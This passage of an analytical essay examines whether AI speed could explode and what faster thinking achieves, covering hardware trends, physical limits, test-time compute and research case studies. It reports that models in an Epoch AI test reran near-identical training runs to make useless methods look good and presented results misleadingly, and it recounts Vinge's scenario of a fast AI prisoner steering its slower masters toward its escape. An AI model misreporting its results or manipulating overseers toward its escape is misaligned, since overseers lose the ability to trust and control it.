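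Chalmers points out that a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. He also gives an example that combines them, in which each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, the machine would be about 1,000 times as fast as the first but, if we take the 10% literally, only 2.6 times as intelligent.

### When part of the work keeps to the calendar

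Before an AI can run on a new chip, someone has to manufacture and test it, and a factory doesn't run faster because the designers think faster. Suppose that half of each eighteen-month cycle is thinking, which speeds up, and the other half takes nine months by the calendar however fast the AIs are. Then *n* doublings take

*nT*/2 + *T*(1 − 2^(−*n*))

The second term levels off at eighteen months, but the first grows by nine months with every doubling. After the first few doublings, the thinking takes almost no calendar time. Speed then doubles every nine months, which is exponential growth at twice the original rate rather than an explosion.

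| Share of each cycle that keeps to the calendar | Time to 10 times human speed | Time to 100 times | Time to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (steady doubling) | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 14.9 years |
| Half | 3.8 years | 6.5 years | 9.0 years |
| A tenth | 2.9 years | 3.7 years | 4.2 years |
| None (speed explosion) | 2.7 years | 2.97 years | 2.997 years |

This applies Amdahl's reasoning to each design cycle. If a share *q* of the cycle takes the same time however fast the AIs think, the doubling time cannot fall below *qT*. Even a share of one tenth prevents the explosion from reaching infinite speed, although a doubling time of 55 days would still be extraordinary. A small share hardly affects the time to reach ten times human speed, because the AIs are not yet fast enough for waiting to take up most of the cycle.

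Nobody knows what the share would be. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 2.1 years as the time to build a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, which is longer than the whole cycle in these calculations. But companies can build several data centres at once, and the AIs that design chips could move to the first new chips without waiting for a new building. The relevant delay is the time from finishing a design to having enough working chips to run those AIs.

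A faster transition also leaves less time for thinking. Suppose one AI works continuously through ten doublings and moves to faster hardware only after each doubling is complete. Under steady doubling, it does about 1,530 subjective years of thinking before it reaches 1,000 times human speed. If half of each cycle takes a fixed amount of calendar time, it does about 775. In the pure speed explosion it does only fifteen, because each doubling takes eighteen subjective months by definition. A civilisation that went through a speed explosion would have very fast machines almost at once, but little time to think about anything else during the transition.

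### How fast hardware is improving now

A processor's clock speed, the number of basic cycles it completes each second, stalled in the mid-2000s at about three or four billion because faster chips produced more heat than engineers could cheaply remove. If it had kept doubling every eighteen months from three billion in 2005, processors in 2026 would run at 49 trillion cycles a second. Chipmakers instead used their extra transistors to put more processing units side by side.

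Bostrom, who anticipated this shift in 2000, had argued in his original paper that the brain does so much of its work in parallel that many moderately fast processors would be enough. Yudkowsky made a similar assumption in 2008. Adding processors may make a brain emulation faster until every part that could work at the same time has its own processor, but current language models stop getting faster after a few dozen chips.

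Most of the available growth figures measure price or total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence range of 36% to 66%. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that a single chip's performance has grown by 36% a year at one standard level of precision. Total memory bandwidth, the amount of data that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read from memory each second, has grown much faster. Epoch AI puts it at 70 million terabytes a second.

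| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of one AI chip | 1.36 times | 2.3 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped | 4.1 times | 6 months |

In 2000, Bostrom recommended measuring performance per dollar, which has a doubling time close to his figure of eighteen months. The totals grow faster mainly because companies buy more chips every year. None of the four rates measures how quickly one mind could speed up.

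Erdil derives how fast a given language model can run if its owner ignores cost and uses the number of chips that makes it fastest. For a large model spread over many chips, the minimum time per token falls roughly with the cube root of each chip's memory bandwidth. For Llama 3 70B, eight times the bandwidth makes the model a little more than twice as fast. To do better, engineers also have to shorten the delay each time the chips exchange data.

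Erdil's calculated top speeds for that model on Nvidia's 2017 and 2022 chips imply a doubling time of about nine years. At that rate, the same model would take 31 years to become ten times as fast and over ninety to become 1,000 times as fast. This estimate rests on two chips and one model, and it may be too pessimistic. Erdil notes that a few years ago companies considered ten tokens a second good enough because people read at about that speed. Engineers had little reason to make single copies faster until models began to reason at length and work as agents. Specialised chips already well exceed these speeds. Still, the figures are a strong reason to doubt that one unchanged mind would automatically double in speed every eighteen months.

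Software may make up much of the difference. The price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen quickly, though estimates vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one range of 10 to 1,000 times a year, and another study that found 24.5 times on one mathematics test and 3.2 times on another. These falls reflect cheaper hardware and stronger competition as well as better software. According to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), efficiency improves by around three times a year after dividing out the fall in hardware prices and looking only at open models to reduce the effect of competition.

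Greater efficiency can mean that a smaller model does the same work. Erdil's rule is that speed rises with the square root of the reduction in weights, so a model with a third as many weights would write 1.7 times as fast. If each year's threefold gain came entirely from smaller models, speed at equal quality would double about every fifteen months. That is slightly faster than Bostrom's rate, but it comes from the software progress that he set aside for the sake of argument. The estimate is uncertain because some of the gain may have come from other changes, such as models needing fewer tokens to reach an answer, which would speed up the work by a different amount. Companies can also sometimes speed up a model after releasing it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI employee's announcement that the company had made GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark about 30% faster.

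### Hardware overhang

All these calculations start with an AI that has only enough hardware to think at human speed, but far more might already exist when human-level software arrives. The computing power beyond what one copy needs is called a hardware overhang.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg discuss a common argument that cheap hardware will soon lead to human-level AI. As Sandberg summarised their reply in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. This suggested to them that progress might depend on rare insights and on experiments that people have to do one after another.

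If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can afford a large enough computer. It will need nearly all of that computer, leaving little for a faster version or more copies, so progress will at first be no faster than hardware growth. But if software is the main obstacle, computers will go on improving while researchers look for the missing idea. If they find it fifteen years after suitable hardware becomes affordable, and computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, the same money will then buy about 1,000 times as much computing power as the AI needs. That increase will be available as soon as the AI exists, whereas in the first case its owners would have to wait fifteen years for it.

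Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late, and that it is hard to argue consistently for a late but smooth arrival. This reasoning is sound if the hardware needed for human-level AI stays fixed while researchers look for the software, but weaker if the software they find uses whatever hardware is available. Many of the recent improvements in AI came from using more computing power, so a late human-level AI might also be a very large one, leaving less spare computing power than the calculation suggests.

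#### Training a model and running it

The way developers train AI models now creates an overhang even if human-level software arrives early. A model processes trillions of tokens in training, and learning from one token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing one. When training ends, the developer has computers powerful enough to run a huge number of copies of the model.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Writing a token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. If training lasted 100 days and the model uses 100 billion weights per token (both figures are guesses), the same computers could do the arithmetic for 290 million tokens a second. That is enough for nearly five million copies of the model, each writing 60 tokens a second. Reading from memory would slow the computers a great deal, but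 even a tenth of that output would support almost half a million copies.

The world's total capacity is larger still. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips in use at the end of 2025 could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model similar to Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. The lower figure applies when the model handles long texts. At 60 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 8 million to 330 million copies. Capacity more than triples each year. The owners of these chips would not give them all to one new model, and the company that trained it would also want its computers for experiments and for training the next one. But human-level AI would be worth so much that it would probably get a large share.

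The interval could therefore be close to zero for total thinking. Within days of finishing a training run, a company could go from having no human-level AI to having as many AI workers as there are people in a large country's research system. But the spare computers can't make one copy 1,000 times as fast, for the reasons that limit any language model spread across many chips. An overhang could make each copy modestly faster by letting it run on more chips and share them with fewer users. Larger increases in speed would need different hardware or a different kind of model.

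### Physical limits

The speed explosion reaches infinite speed in theory, so something must stop it in practice. Sandberg's review of the physical limits notes that quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, which is shorter for systems with more energy. A one-kilogram computer that turned all its mass into energy for computing could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Its contents would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so this is a limit in principle only.

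Computers made of ordinary matter reach their limit much sooner. Transistors and optical devices can switch in about a trillionth of a second. Above 10^15 changes a second, each change takes more energy than the material's chemical bonds can withstand, and the computer starts to break apart. Sandberg estimates that current computers would have to switch about 100,000 times faster to reach this limit. If speed doubled every eighteen months, they would reach it in 25 years. In the pure speed explosion, they would reach it sixteen minutes before the end of year three.

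Faster computers also have to be smaller. Light travels about thirty centimetres in a nanosecond, and no signal can travel faster, so a computer with a one-nanosecond cycle can be no more than about thirty centimetres across if all its parts have to exchange information in each cycle. The limit is 0.3 millimetres for a cycle of one picosecond, and 300 nanometres for a cycle of one femtosecond, which is a thousandth of a picosecond. Making the cycle 1,000 times shorter reduces the maximum volume by a factor of a billion, and so reduces the amount of information the computer can use in each cycle. Even at one bit per atom, a cube 300 nanometres across would hold only about five billion bits, while the weights of Llama 3 70B take up more than a trillion.

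A brain-sized computer could think 1,000 times as fast as a person even if its signals travelled far slower than light. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and light is three million times as fast.

A mind spread over a data centre would run into the limit much earlier. Suppose a model needs 320 exchanges of data per token, as Llama 3 70B does when it runs on many chips, and has to write 60,000 tokens a second, about 1,000 times as fast as today's strongest models. Each exchange could take no more than 52 nanoseconds, even if the arithmetic took no time at all. Light travels less than sixteen metres in that time, and signals in optical fibre travel about eleven. The chips would have to sit close together, and most of the computing power in a large data centre would be too far away to help, though it could still run other copies of the model.

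Sandberg also estimated how much further the cost of computing could fall by fitting S-shaped curves, which assume that growth will eventually end, to historical data on operations per second per dollar. His median estimate was an improvement of about twenty orders of magnitude, with a 95% probability of at least another factor of 100,000. I don't put much weight on these numbers, because an S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential one until growth begins to slow, so it is hard to tell from early data where growth will stop.

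### The objection that growth will slow down

Growth might slow down long before it reaches a physical limit. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which disputes the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One model he criticises, from Bostrom (2014), has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becoming infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, and that growth which looks explosive often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

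Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. His examples include Moore's law, which took eighteen times as much research to sustain in 2014 as in 1971. He thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

The semiconductor figures give a rough estimate of how much this would slow a speed explosion. If chips doubled in capacity every two years over that period, each doubling needed about 14% more research than the one before. If the same is true of the AIs' work, each cycle takes 57% as long as the previous one, instead of half as long. The limit moves from 3 years to 3.5, and the machines still reach 1,000 times human speed just before it. Harder ideas alone would prevent the explosion only if the thinking needed doubled each time the speed doubled.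 The estimate is biased toward a faster explosion because it treats all the additional research as thinking that one fast mind could do, whereas the historical increase included more people, equipment and money.

A thousandfold speed-up also needs much less growth than the claims that Thorstad attacks. It takes ten doublings, and even if progress then stopped for good, the machines would do 1,000 years of thinking in a year. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He probably would not count a factor of 1,000 as a hop, since he lists Loosemore and Goertzel's range of 100 to 1,000 times among the ambitious claims. But he is discussing increases in intelligence, and some of his evidence does not apply to speed. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling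 of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. This is good evidence against expecting a machine with 1,000 times the computing power to be 1,000 times as intelligent, but a machine doesn't need to be any more intelligent to do the same thinking in a thousandth of the time.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks does apply to speed. Improving hardware means mining materials, building factories and supplying large amounts of energy, and he doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. If any of them has to happen in every design cycle, it limits how quickly speed can double. In the calculation where half of each cycle takes a fixed amount of calendar time, reaching 1,000 times human speed takes nine years instead of three. Such bottlenecks would rule out a sudden explosion, but they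 would also give fast machines more time to think before much faster ones replace them.

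## What more thinking per day makes possible, and whether it can replace ability

A forty-year career at 2,000 working hours a year contains 80,000 hours of thought. Running nonstop, a machine that thinks five times as fast as a person would do that much thinking in less than two years, and one that thinks 1,000 times as fast would do it in 80 hours. If factories and power supplies hold back the next generation of hardware for several years, the machines could do many careers' worth of thinking in the meantime. That much competent thinking would transform some kinds of work but hardly affect others, and some problems may need a better mind rather than more time.

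### Where speed changes what is achievable

The most obvious gain from speed is more results in the same period. Sandberg notes that the total value of those results rises in proportion only if the extra supply doesn't lower the price. An AI that reviews a thousand contracts in the time a lawyer needs for one won't earn a thousand times the lawyer's fee once every firm has such an AI.

Speed matters more when a result becomes useless after a certain time. Suppose a forecast of the weather 24 hours ahead takes 72 hours to compute, so it arrives two days after the weather. A computer five times as fast would take 14.4 hours, leaving more than nine hours of warning. A computer 1,000 times as fast would take about four minutes, but the fivefold speedup was already enough to make the forecast useful. Sandberg gives a similar example of route planning for drivers. People plan a trip in a few minutes,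 so navigation systems were good enough once they could do it in under a minute, and more speed after that only made them more convenient.

The length of a human life also limits what one person can work out. Suppose a proof requires 200 working years of connected thought by one mind. No mathematician could finish it, and a series of mathematicians could do so only if each one first learned everything the last had understood. A machine working without breaks would finish in nine years at five times human speed, and in seventeen days at 1,000 times. Companies and governments have shorter deadlines, such as the next budget period. Sandberg adds that a project can run out of time because the situation has changed too much.

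In some races, nearly all the gain goes to whoever comes first. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond lead in financial trading is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Part of that gain is zero-sum, because a trader who moves up the queue pushes another down, so the figure overstates the total benefit of the speed to everyone.

While computers are still getting faster, it can even pay to start a long calculation later, a point that Sandberg takes from Gottbrath and colleagues (1999). Suppose speed doubles every eighteen months. A calculation that would take *L* years on today's computer, started after a wait of *w* years, finishes after

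*w* + *L* / 2^(*w*/1.5) years

For a twenty-year calculation, the best choice is to wait 4.8 years before starting, which gives a result after 7.0 years in total. A calculation that takes less than 2.2 years should start at once. An AI that can move to each faster computer as it appears does better, completing twenty subjective years of thought in about five years. But it does most of that thinking near the end, so starting a year later would delay the result by only about six weeks. A long project therefore loses little by waiting during the slow early part of the interval, and an early start matters mainly for short or urgent work.

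### What a discovery is worth

Bostrom's "A little theory of problems", which Sandberg summarises, treats a discovery as making information available earlier than it otherwise would have been. The discovery's value is therefore the value of having that information in the meantime. If a cure saves 100,000 lives a year and somebody else would have found it ten years later, the discoverer saved a million lives, however many the cure goes on to save.

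On this view, people should prioritize valuable problems that one more unit of effort would solve much sooner. With faster computers, a unit of effort achieves more on every problem that depends on computation. Sandberg concludes that these problems should take priority over equally important ones that computation can't speed up.

A recent discovery in cryptography illustrates the theory. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message is authentic, designed to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. It was a third-round candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos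 Preview then found, developed and checked a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in a lattice would permit an attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one, and the resulting attack halves the effective key length. HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would remove much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the competition on July 29, the day after Anthropic published it.

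Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the value of the discovery depends on when somebody else would have found the symmetry. If a reviewer would have found it a year later, Mythos saved about a year of work on a candidate that was going to fail. If nobody would have found it until NIST had made HAWK a standard and companies had built it into their products, those 60 hours also saved the cost of replacing it. Users with large keys would have lost some of their safety margin, but the attack is still too slow to break those keys. Researchers do sometimes find flaws late. Anthropic mentions SIKE, another candidate from NIST's search for quantum-resistant schemes, which researchers eventually broke completely in an hour on a laptop.

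Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but this ratio isn't a speed-up factor. The reviewers had other work, several copies of Mythos worked on the problem together, and nobody knows how long a human expert would have needed to find the symmetry.

Bostrom's reasoning also implies that each discovery is worth less once every laboratory has fast machines. If a rival's AI would have found the symmetry four days later, finding it first gave the world the result only four days sooner. Science as a whole could still move forward by decades, because all the discoveries would come earlier.

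### How far speed reaches on harder problems

The HAWK attack also shows how little raw speed can achieve against some problems. Cryptographers had thought a full attack on the smallest version would take about 2^64 steps, and the new attack takes 2^38, which is 67 million times fewer. If computer speed doubled every eighteen months, an attacker using the old method would have had to wait 39 years for the same gain.

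The benefit of a speed-up depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, *n*. If the work grows in proportion to *n*, a machine that is *s* times as fast can handle a problem *s* times as large in the same time. If the work grows as the cube of *n*, the largest solvable size grows only by the cube root of *s*. If the work doubles with each unit added to *n*, the speed-up adds just log₂ *s* units. For a machine that can currently handle a problem of size 100 by its deadline, this gives:

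| Work grows as | Example | Largest size now | Five times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | Reading *n* documents | 100 | 500 | 100,000 |
| *n*² | Comparing each of *n* documents with every other | 100 | 224 | 3,162 |
| *n*³ | Solving *n* simultaneous linear equations by the standard method | 100 | 171 | 1,000 |
| 2^*n* | Trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices | 100 | 102 | about 110 |

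The writer Ramez Naam uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that AI won't transform the world suddenly. He says the work needed to solve most interesting problems grows much faster than the size of the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to him, quotes his example of computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard, because even the fastest and least accurate methods need work that grows as *n*², where *n* is the size of the system. A trillionfold increase in computing power lets such a method handle systems a million times as large. If the work grows as 2^*n*, the same increase adds about 40 to *n*.

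Naam also applies the argument to designing minds. If the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence required, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. This figure doesn't fit his own assumptions. If a team of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, the team can do four units of work in the time available. The AI can do eight, enough to build a successor of intelligence 2.83, which is 41% more intelligent than itself. Each later generation improves by less, and intelligence levels off at 4. Progress still slows down, as Naam concludes, but this calculation holds speed fixed. If every AI generation thinks five times as fast as the original team, it does five times the work and the limit rises from 4 to 20. I wouldn't take these units of intelligence seriously as a measurement, but in Naam's model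 speed does make up for ability.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* also disputes the premise that useful problems are as hard as the table's lower rows suggest. The steep growth rates usually apply to exact solutions of the worst possible cases, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. No known method solves every large case efficiently, but programs have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1.9 million places within 0.05% of the best possible length. Sandberg makes the same point about 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for many variables so that a long list of conditions holds. It belongs to the same class of hard problems, but circuit designers routinely use programs that solve practical cases.

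Better algorithms can also move a problem up the table. The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, reduced the work from *n*² steps to about *n* log *n*. For a million data points, that cuts a trillion steps to about 20 million, a bigger gain than a 1,000-fold speed-up. Engineers can sometimes change the task instead. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can still find its way if somebody puts barcodes on the floor.

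These replies are convincing for most practical work, where a nearly perfect answer will do. They are weaker for cryptography, because designers deliberately choose hard problems and an almost correct key is useless. Even in cryptography, a new idea was enough to weaken HAWK. But its designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key length, and an attacker would then have needed another new idea.

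The replies also change what speed is useful for. Running the old Fourier method faster would never have produced the new one. A fast mind could spend subjective years looking for better methods, but whether it found any would depend on its ability.

### Can a fast mind do what a better mind does?

Chalmers assumes speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so making a mind faster, with no other relevant change, does not make it more intelligent. This is a sensible definition, but it leaves open how much a faster mind can accomplish. For the sake of his argument, Chalmers also measures intelligence entirely by a system's output, which depends partly on the time available. If two students are equally good at mathematics but one thinks twice as fast, the faster student will get a higher mark in an exam that is too long to finish, though they would do equally well with unlimited time.

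The difference comes from the clock in the exam room, which doesn't speed up with the student. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter develops this distinction between a mind and its surroundings. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world and argues that whether anyone perceives an explosion of intelligence depends on what gets faster. The main cases work out as follows:

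| Mind | Environment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | Unchanged | The mind can think longer before each event, and may decide better. Waiting for anything outside itself takes more subjective time. |
| Unchanged | Faster | The mind has less time to think before each event, and may decide worse. |
| Faster | Faster by the same factor | The mind has as much time for each decision as before. Observers outside get more results per year. |

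If Hutter's whole virtual world speeds up, its inhabitants are in the position described in the last row and have no reason to feel cleverer. Humans outside would see the inhabitants think faster and perhaps, up to a point, become more intelligent. The humans could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until they could no longer follow what was happening.

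An AI that works only on mathematics is also close to that position, because its proof-checking software speeds up with it. An AI that negotiates or competes with humans is in the position in the first row.

As an extreme example of that advantage, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring about an escape. At that ratio, a year of thinking for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. The prisoner is no cleverer than a person, but has months to consider each reply while the masters say one sentence.

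Vinge nevertheless expected a mind that was merely fast to "burn out" after a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of subjective years at a million times human speed. He used the example of a dog thinking fast for a thousand years to argue that a better mind differs in kind from a faster one. He added that the dog's mind might do more if somebody cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

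A thousand years of thought would help a dog little, because it cannot write down an idea, test it and build on it the next year. People can do all of these things, so the comparison with dogs is less persuasive about them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes an ant that, with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, might come to understand human civilization, although the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Scientists already depend on notebooks in this way, and we still say that they understand their own work. Some ideas may be as far beyond people as theorems are beyond dogs, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the problems people care about most require such ideas.

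#### Repeated attempts

A simple calculation shows when time can make up for ability. Suppose a machine has a fixed chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and it can recognise a correct solution when it finds one. If the chance per attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A faster machine can make more attempts before the deadline:

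| Chance per attempt | After 5 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a million | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| One in a thousand | 0.5% | 63% |
| One in ten | 41% | almost 100% |
| Nine in ten | 99.999% | almost 100% |

A mind with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will probably solve it if given a thousand attempts. More attempts don't help a mind that cannot reach the answer at all, and they add little for one that nearly always succeeds on the first try. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a similar pattern in language models. Extra computation helps most when a model is competent but still fails often, while a model that is too weak mostly repeats its failures.

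Both assumptions behind the table are optimistic. Attempts are not independent in practice, because a mind that overlooks an idea once is likely to overlook it again. A machine may also be unable to identify which of its thousand answers is right.

### What more thinking time has achieved

Speed brought early success in board games. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second and made up for weaker judgement by looking further ahead. Exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements, as in the survey that Thorstad cites. A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings, so it would bring roughly ten equal improvements. In chess, such improvements eventually took machines past every human. But chess has two advantages that research rarely has. A chess program can, in principle, always improve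 by searching further, and the rules determine who has won.

Language models can also use more time, by writing out longer reasoning before they answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises an influential 2024 study by Snell and colleagues, in which accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

accuracy ≈ *a* · log(tokens) + *b*

If ten times as many tokens add ten percentage points, five times as many add seven and 1,000 times as many add thirty. Snell and colleagues also found that a smaller model given *k* times the computation while answering could match a model with *k* times as many weights. So within some range, thinking time could replace some of the ability that comes from size.

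Later work found limits to this trade. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models. For each type of model, the best performance kept rising with the computing budget, but no single way of using it was always best. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models that answered in a single pass, and found that accuracy rose with computation and then levelled off, early on school mathematics and much later on competition problems and advanced science questions. Extra computation did not help when a problem was beyond what the model could deduce.

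The two studies are compatible because performance can keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts, and Agarwal and colleagues could switch methods when one stopped working. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three such methods. One is a longer line of reasoning, which is the only one that resembles one person thinking for longer. The others are making many complete attempts and then choosing among them, and searching through partial solutions.

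Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks cases in which a model changes its answer while reasoning, and finds that further reasoning helps less and less and that models sometimes abandon correct answers. Making more attempts is also limited, because new candidates eventually differ little from earlier ones, and unreliable self-criticism can add noise, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). A person with a thousand extra hours could have both problems, but would probably notice after a while and do something else.

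#### Research problems

Most of these experiments use exam questions, for which a model may write a few thousand tokens. For Anthropic's second cryptographic result, Mythos wrote about a billion tokens in total. A person speaking 150 words a minute would take about 42 working years to say that much. Mythos was looking for a better attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that had been weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The key idea came after several days, and the finished attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one.

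The extra thinking produced a result only after a person intervened. In its first runs the model concluded that there was nothing to find, and later it tried to switch to an easier cipher. A researcher sent it a few short messages telling it to keep looking for something new and worth publishing. The messages contained no cryptography, so the model already had the ability it needed. Without them, it would have stopped long before finding the answer, and running it faster would only have made it stop sooner.

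Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) roughly estimates how much working time a better model saves. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they got there about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot with a single task, and people with the older model might not match Fable 5's eight-hour result even if they worked 1.8 times as long.

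*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test of research ability, in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen it. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's score would have been 35% if its method had not also slowed down training.

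Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look good, then presented their results misleadingly. More speed could make this worse by allowing more runs. If a method has no effect and its scores follow a bell curve around zero, the best of ten runs will on average score 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and the best of 1,000 will score 3.2 above.

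Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method in training, but they still couldn't fully match it. This suggests that the difficulty was partly in doing careful experiments, not only in having the idea. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar when it let models run their own research projects. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, and none produced a fundamentally new method.

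Epoch AI's experiment is strong evidence that a large budget did not make up for what these models lacked, but it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time. The models could run only a limited number of experiments, and thinking faster would not have given them more chips. The experiment also covered only one research problem. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Fable 5, one of the models that failed this test, had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials that mathematicians had worked on since 1939. In mathematics, a model can test a step by further reasoning, whereas a researcher who changes a training method has to run it and decide whether a small improvement is real. The same model can therefore be able to benefit from extra thinking in one field but not in another.

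Extra time would be more useful if the machine also became more skilled as it worked. The human experts in METR's 2024 comparison did, and newer models have begun to catch up with them. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially when they play the same board game ten times. Ten games are far less practice than a career provides, and skill at a game may not carry over to research. But a machine that kept learning like this for subjective decades would gain abilities it did not start with.

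## One fast mind or many slower ones

Hardware with 1,000 times the processing power that one human-level AI needs could in principle run one mind at 1,000 times human speed, or 1,000 minds at human speed. Either way, it would produce 1,000 subjective years of thought in a calendar year. By the end of that year, the fast mind could be building on 999 years of its own work, while each slower mind would have one year's experience plus whatever the others told it. This difference hardly matters for some tasks, but there are others that only the fast mind would finish in time.

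### Total work and the critical path

A task's total work, *T*, is the number of steps it takes. Its critical path, *C*, is the number of steps in its longest chain of steps that must be done in order. A worker who does one step an hour needs *T* hours. A team of *N* such workers needs at least *T*/*N* hours and at least *C* hours, however well they divide the work. A single worker who is *N* times as fast needs *T*/*N* hours for any task, serial or parallel.

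According to Sandberg, extra processors save time when the critical path grows more slowly than the total work. When workers add up numbers in pairs, doubling the length of the list doubles the total work but adds only one step to the critical path. When they trace three bodies moving under gravity, every additional moment lengthens both equally. Suppose one addition, or one update of the three positions, takes an hour:

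| Task | Total work (steps) | Critical path (steps) | 1,024 workers | One worker 1,024 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 1,024 numbers | 1,023 | 10 | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Adding 1,048,576 numbers | 1,048,575 | 20 | 1,033 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Tracing three bodies for 1,048,576 moments | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 120 years | 1,024 hours |

The team takes ten times as long as the fast worker on the short list because most of its members soon have nothing left to add. It is only 1% slower on the long list, where everyone is busy almost to the end. Tracing the three bodies occupies one member while the other 1,023 wait. In general, a team can keep up with an equally powerful single worker only if it has far fewer members than *T*/*C*, which is about 100 for the short list and 52,000 for the long one.

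The fast worker can also imitate the team by doing a little of each member's part in turn. Apart from the time lost switching, it never finishes later than the team. The team can't imitate the fast worker, so speed is the better choice whenever the two cost the same and the workers are equally good.

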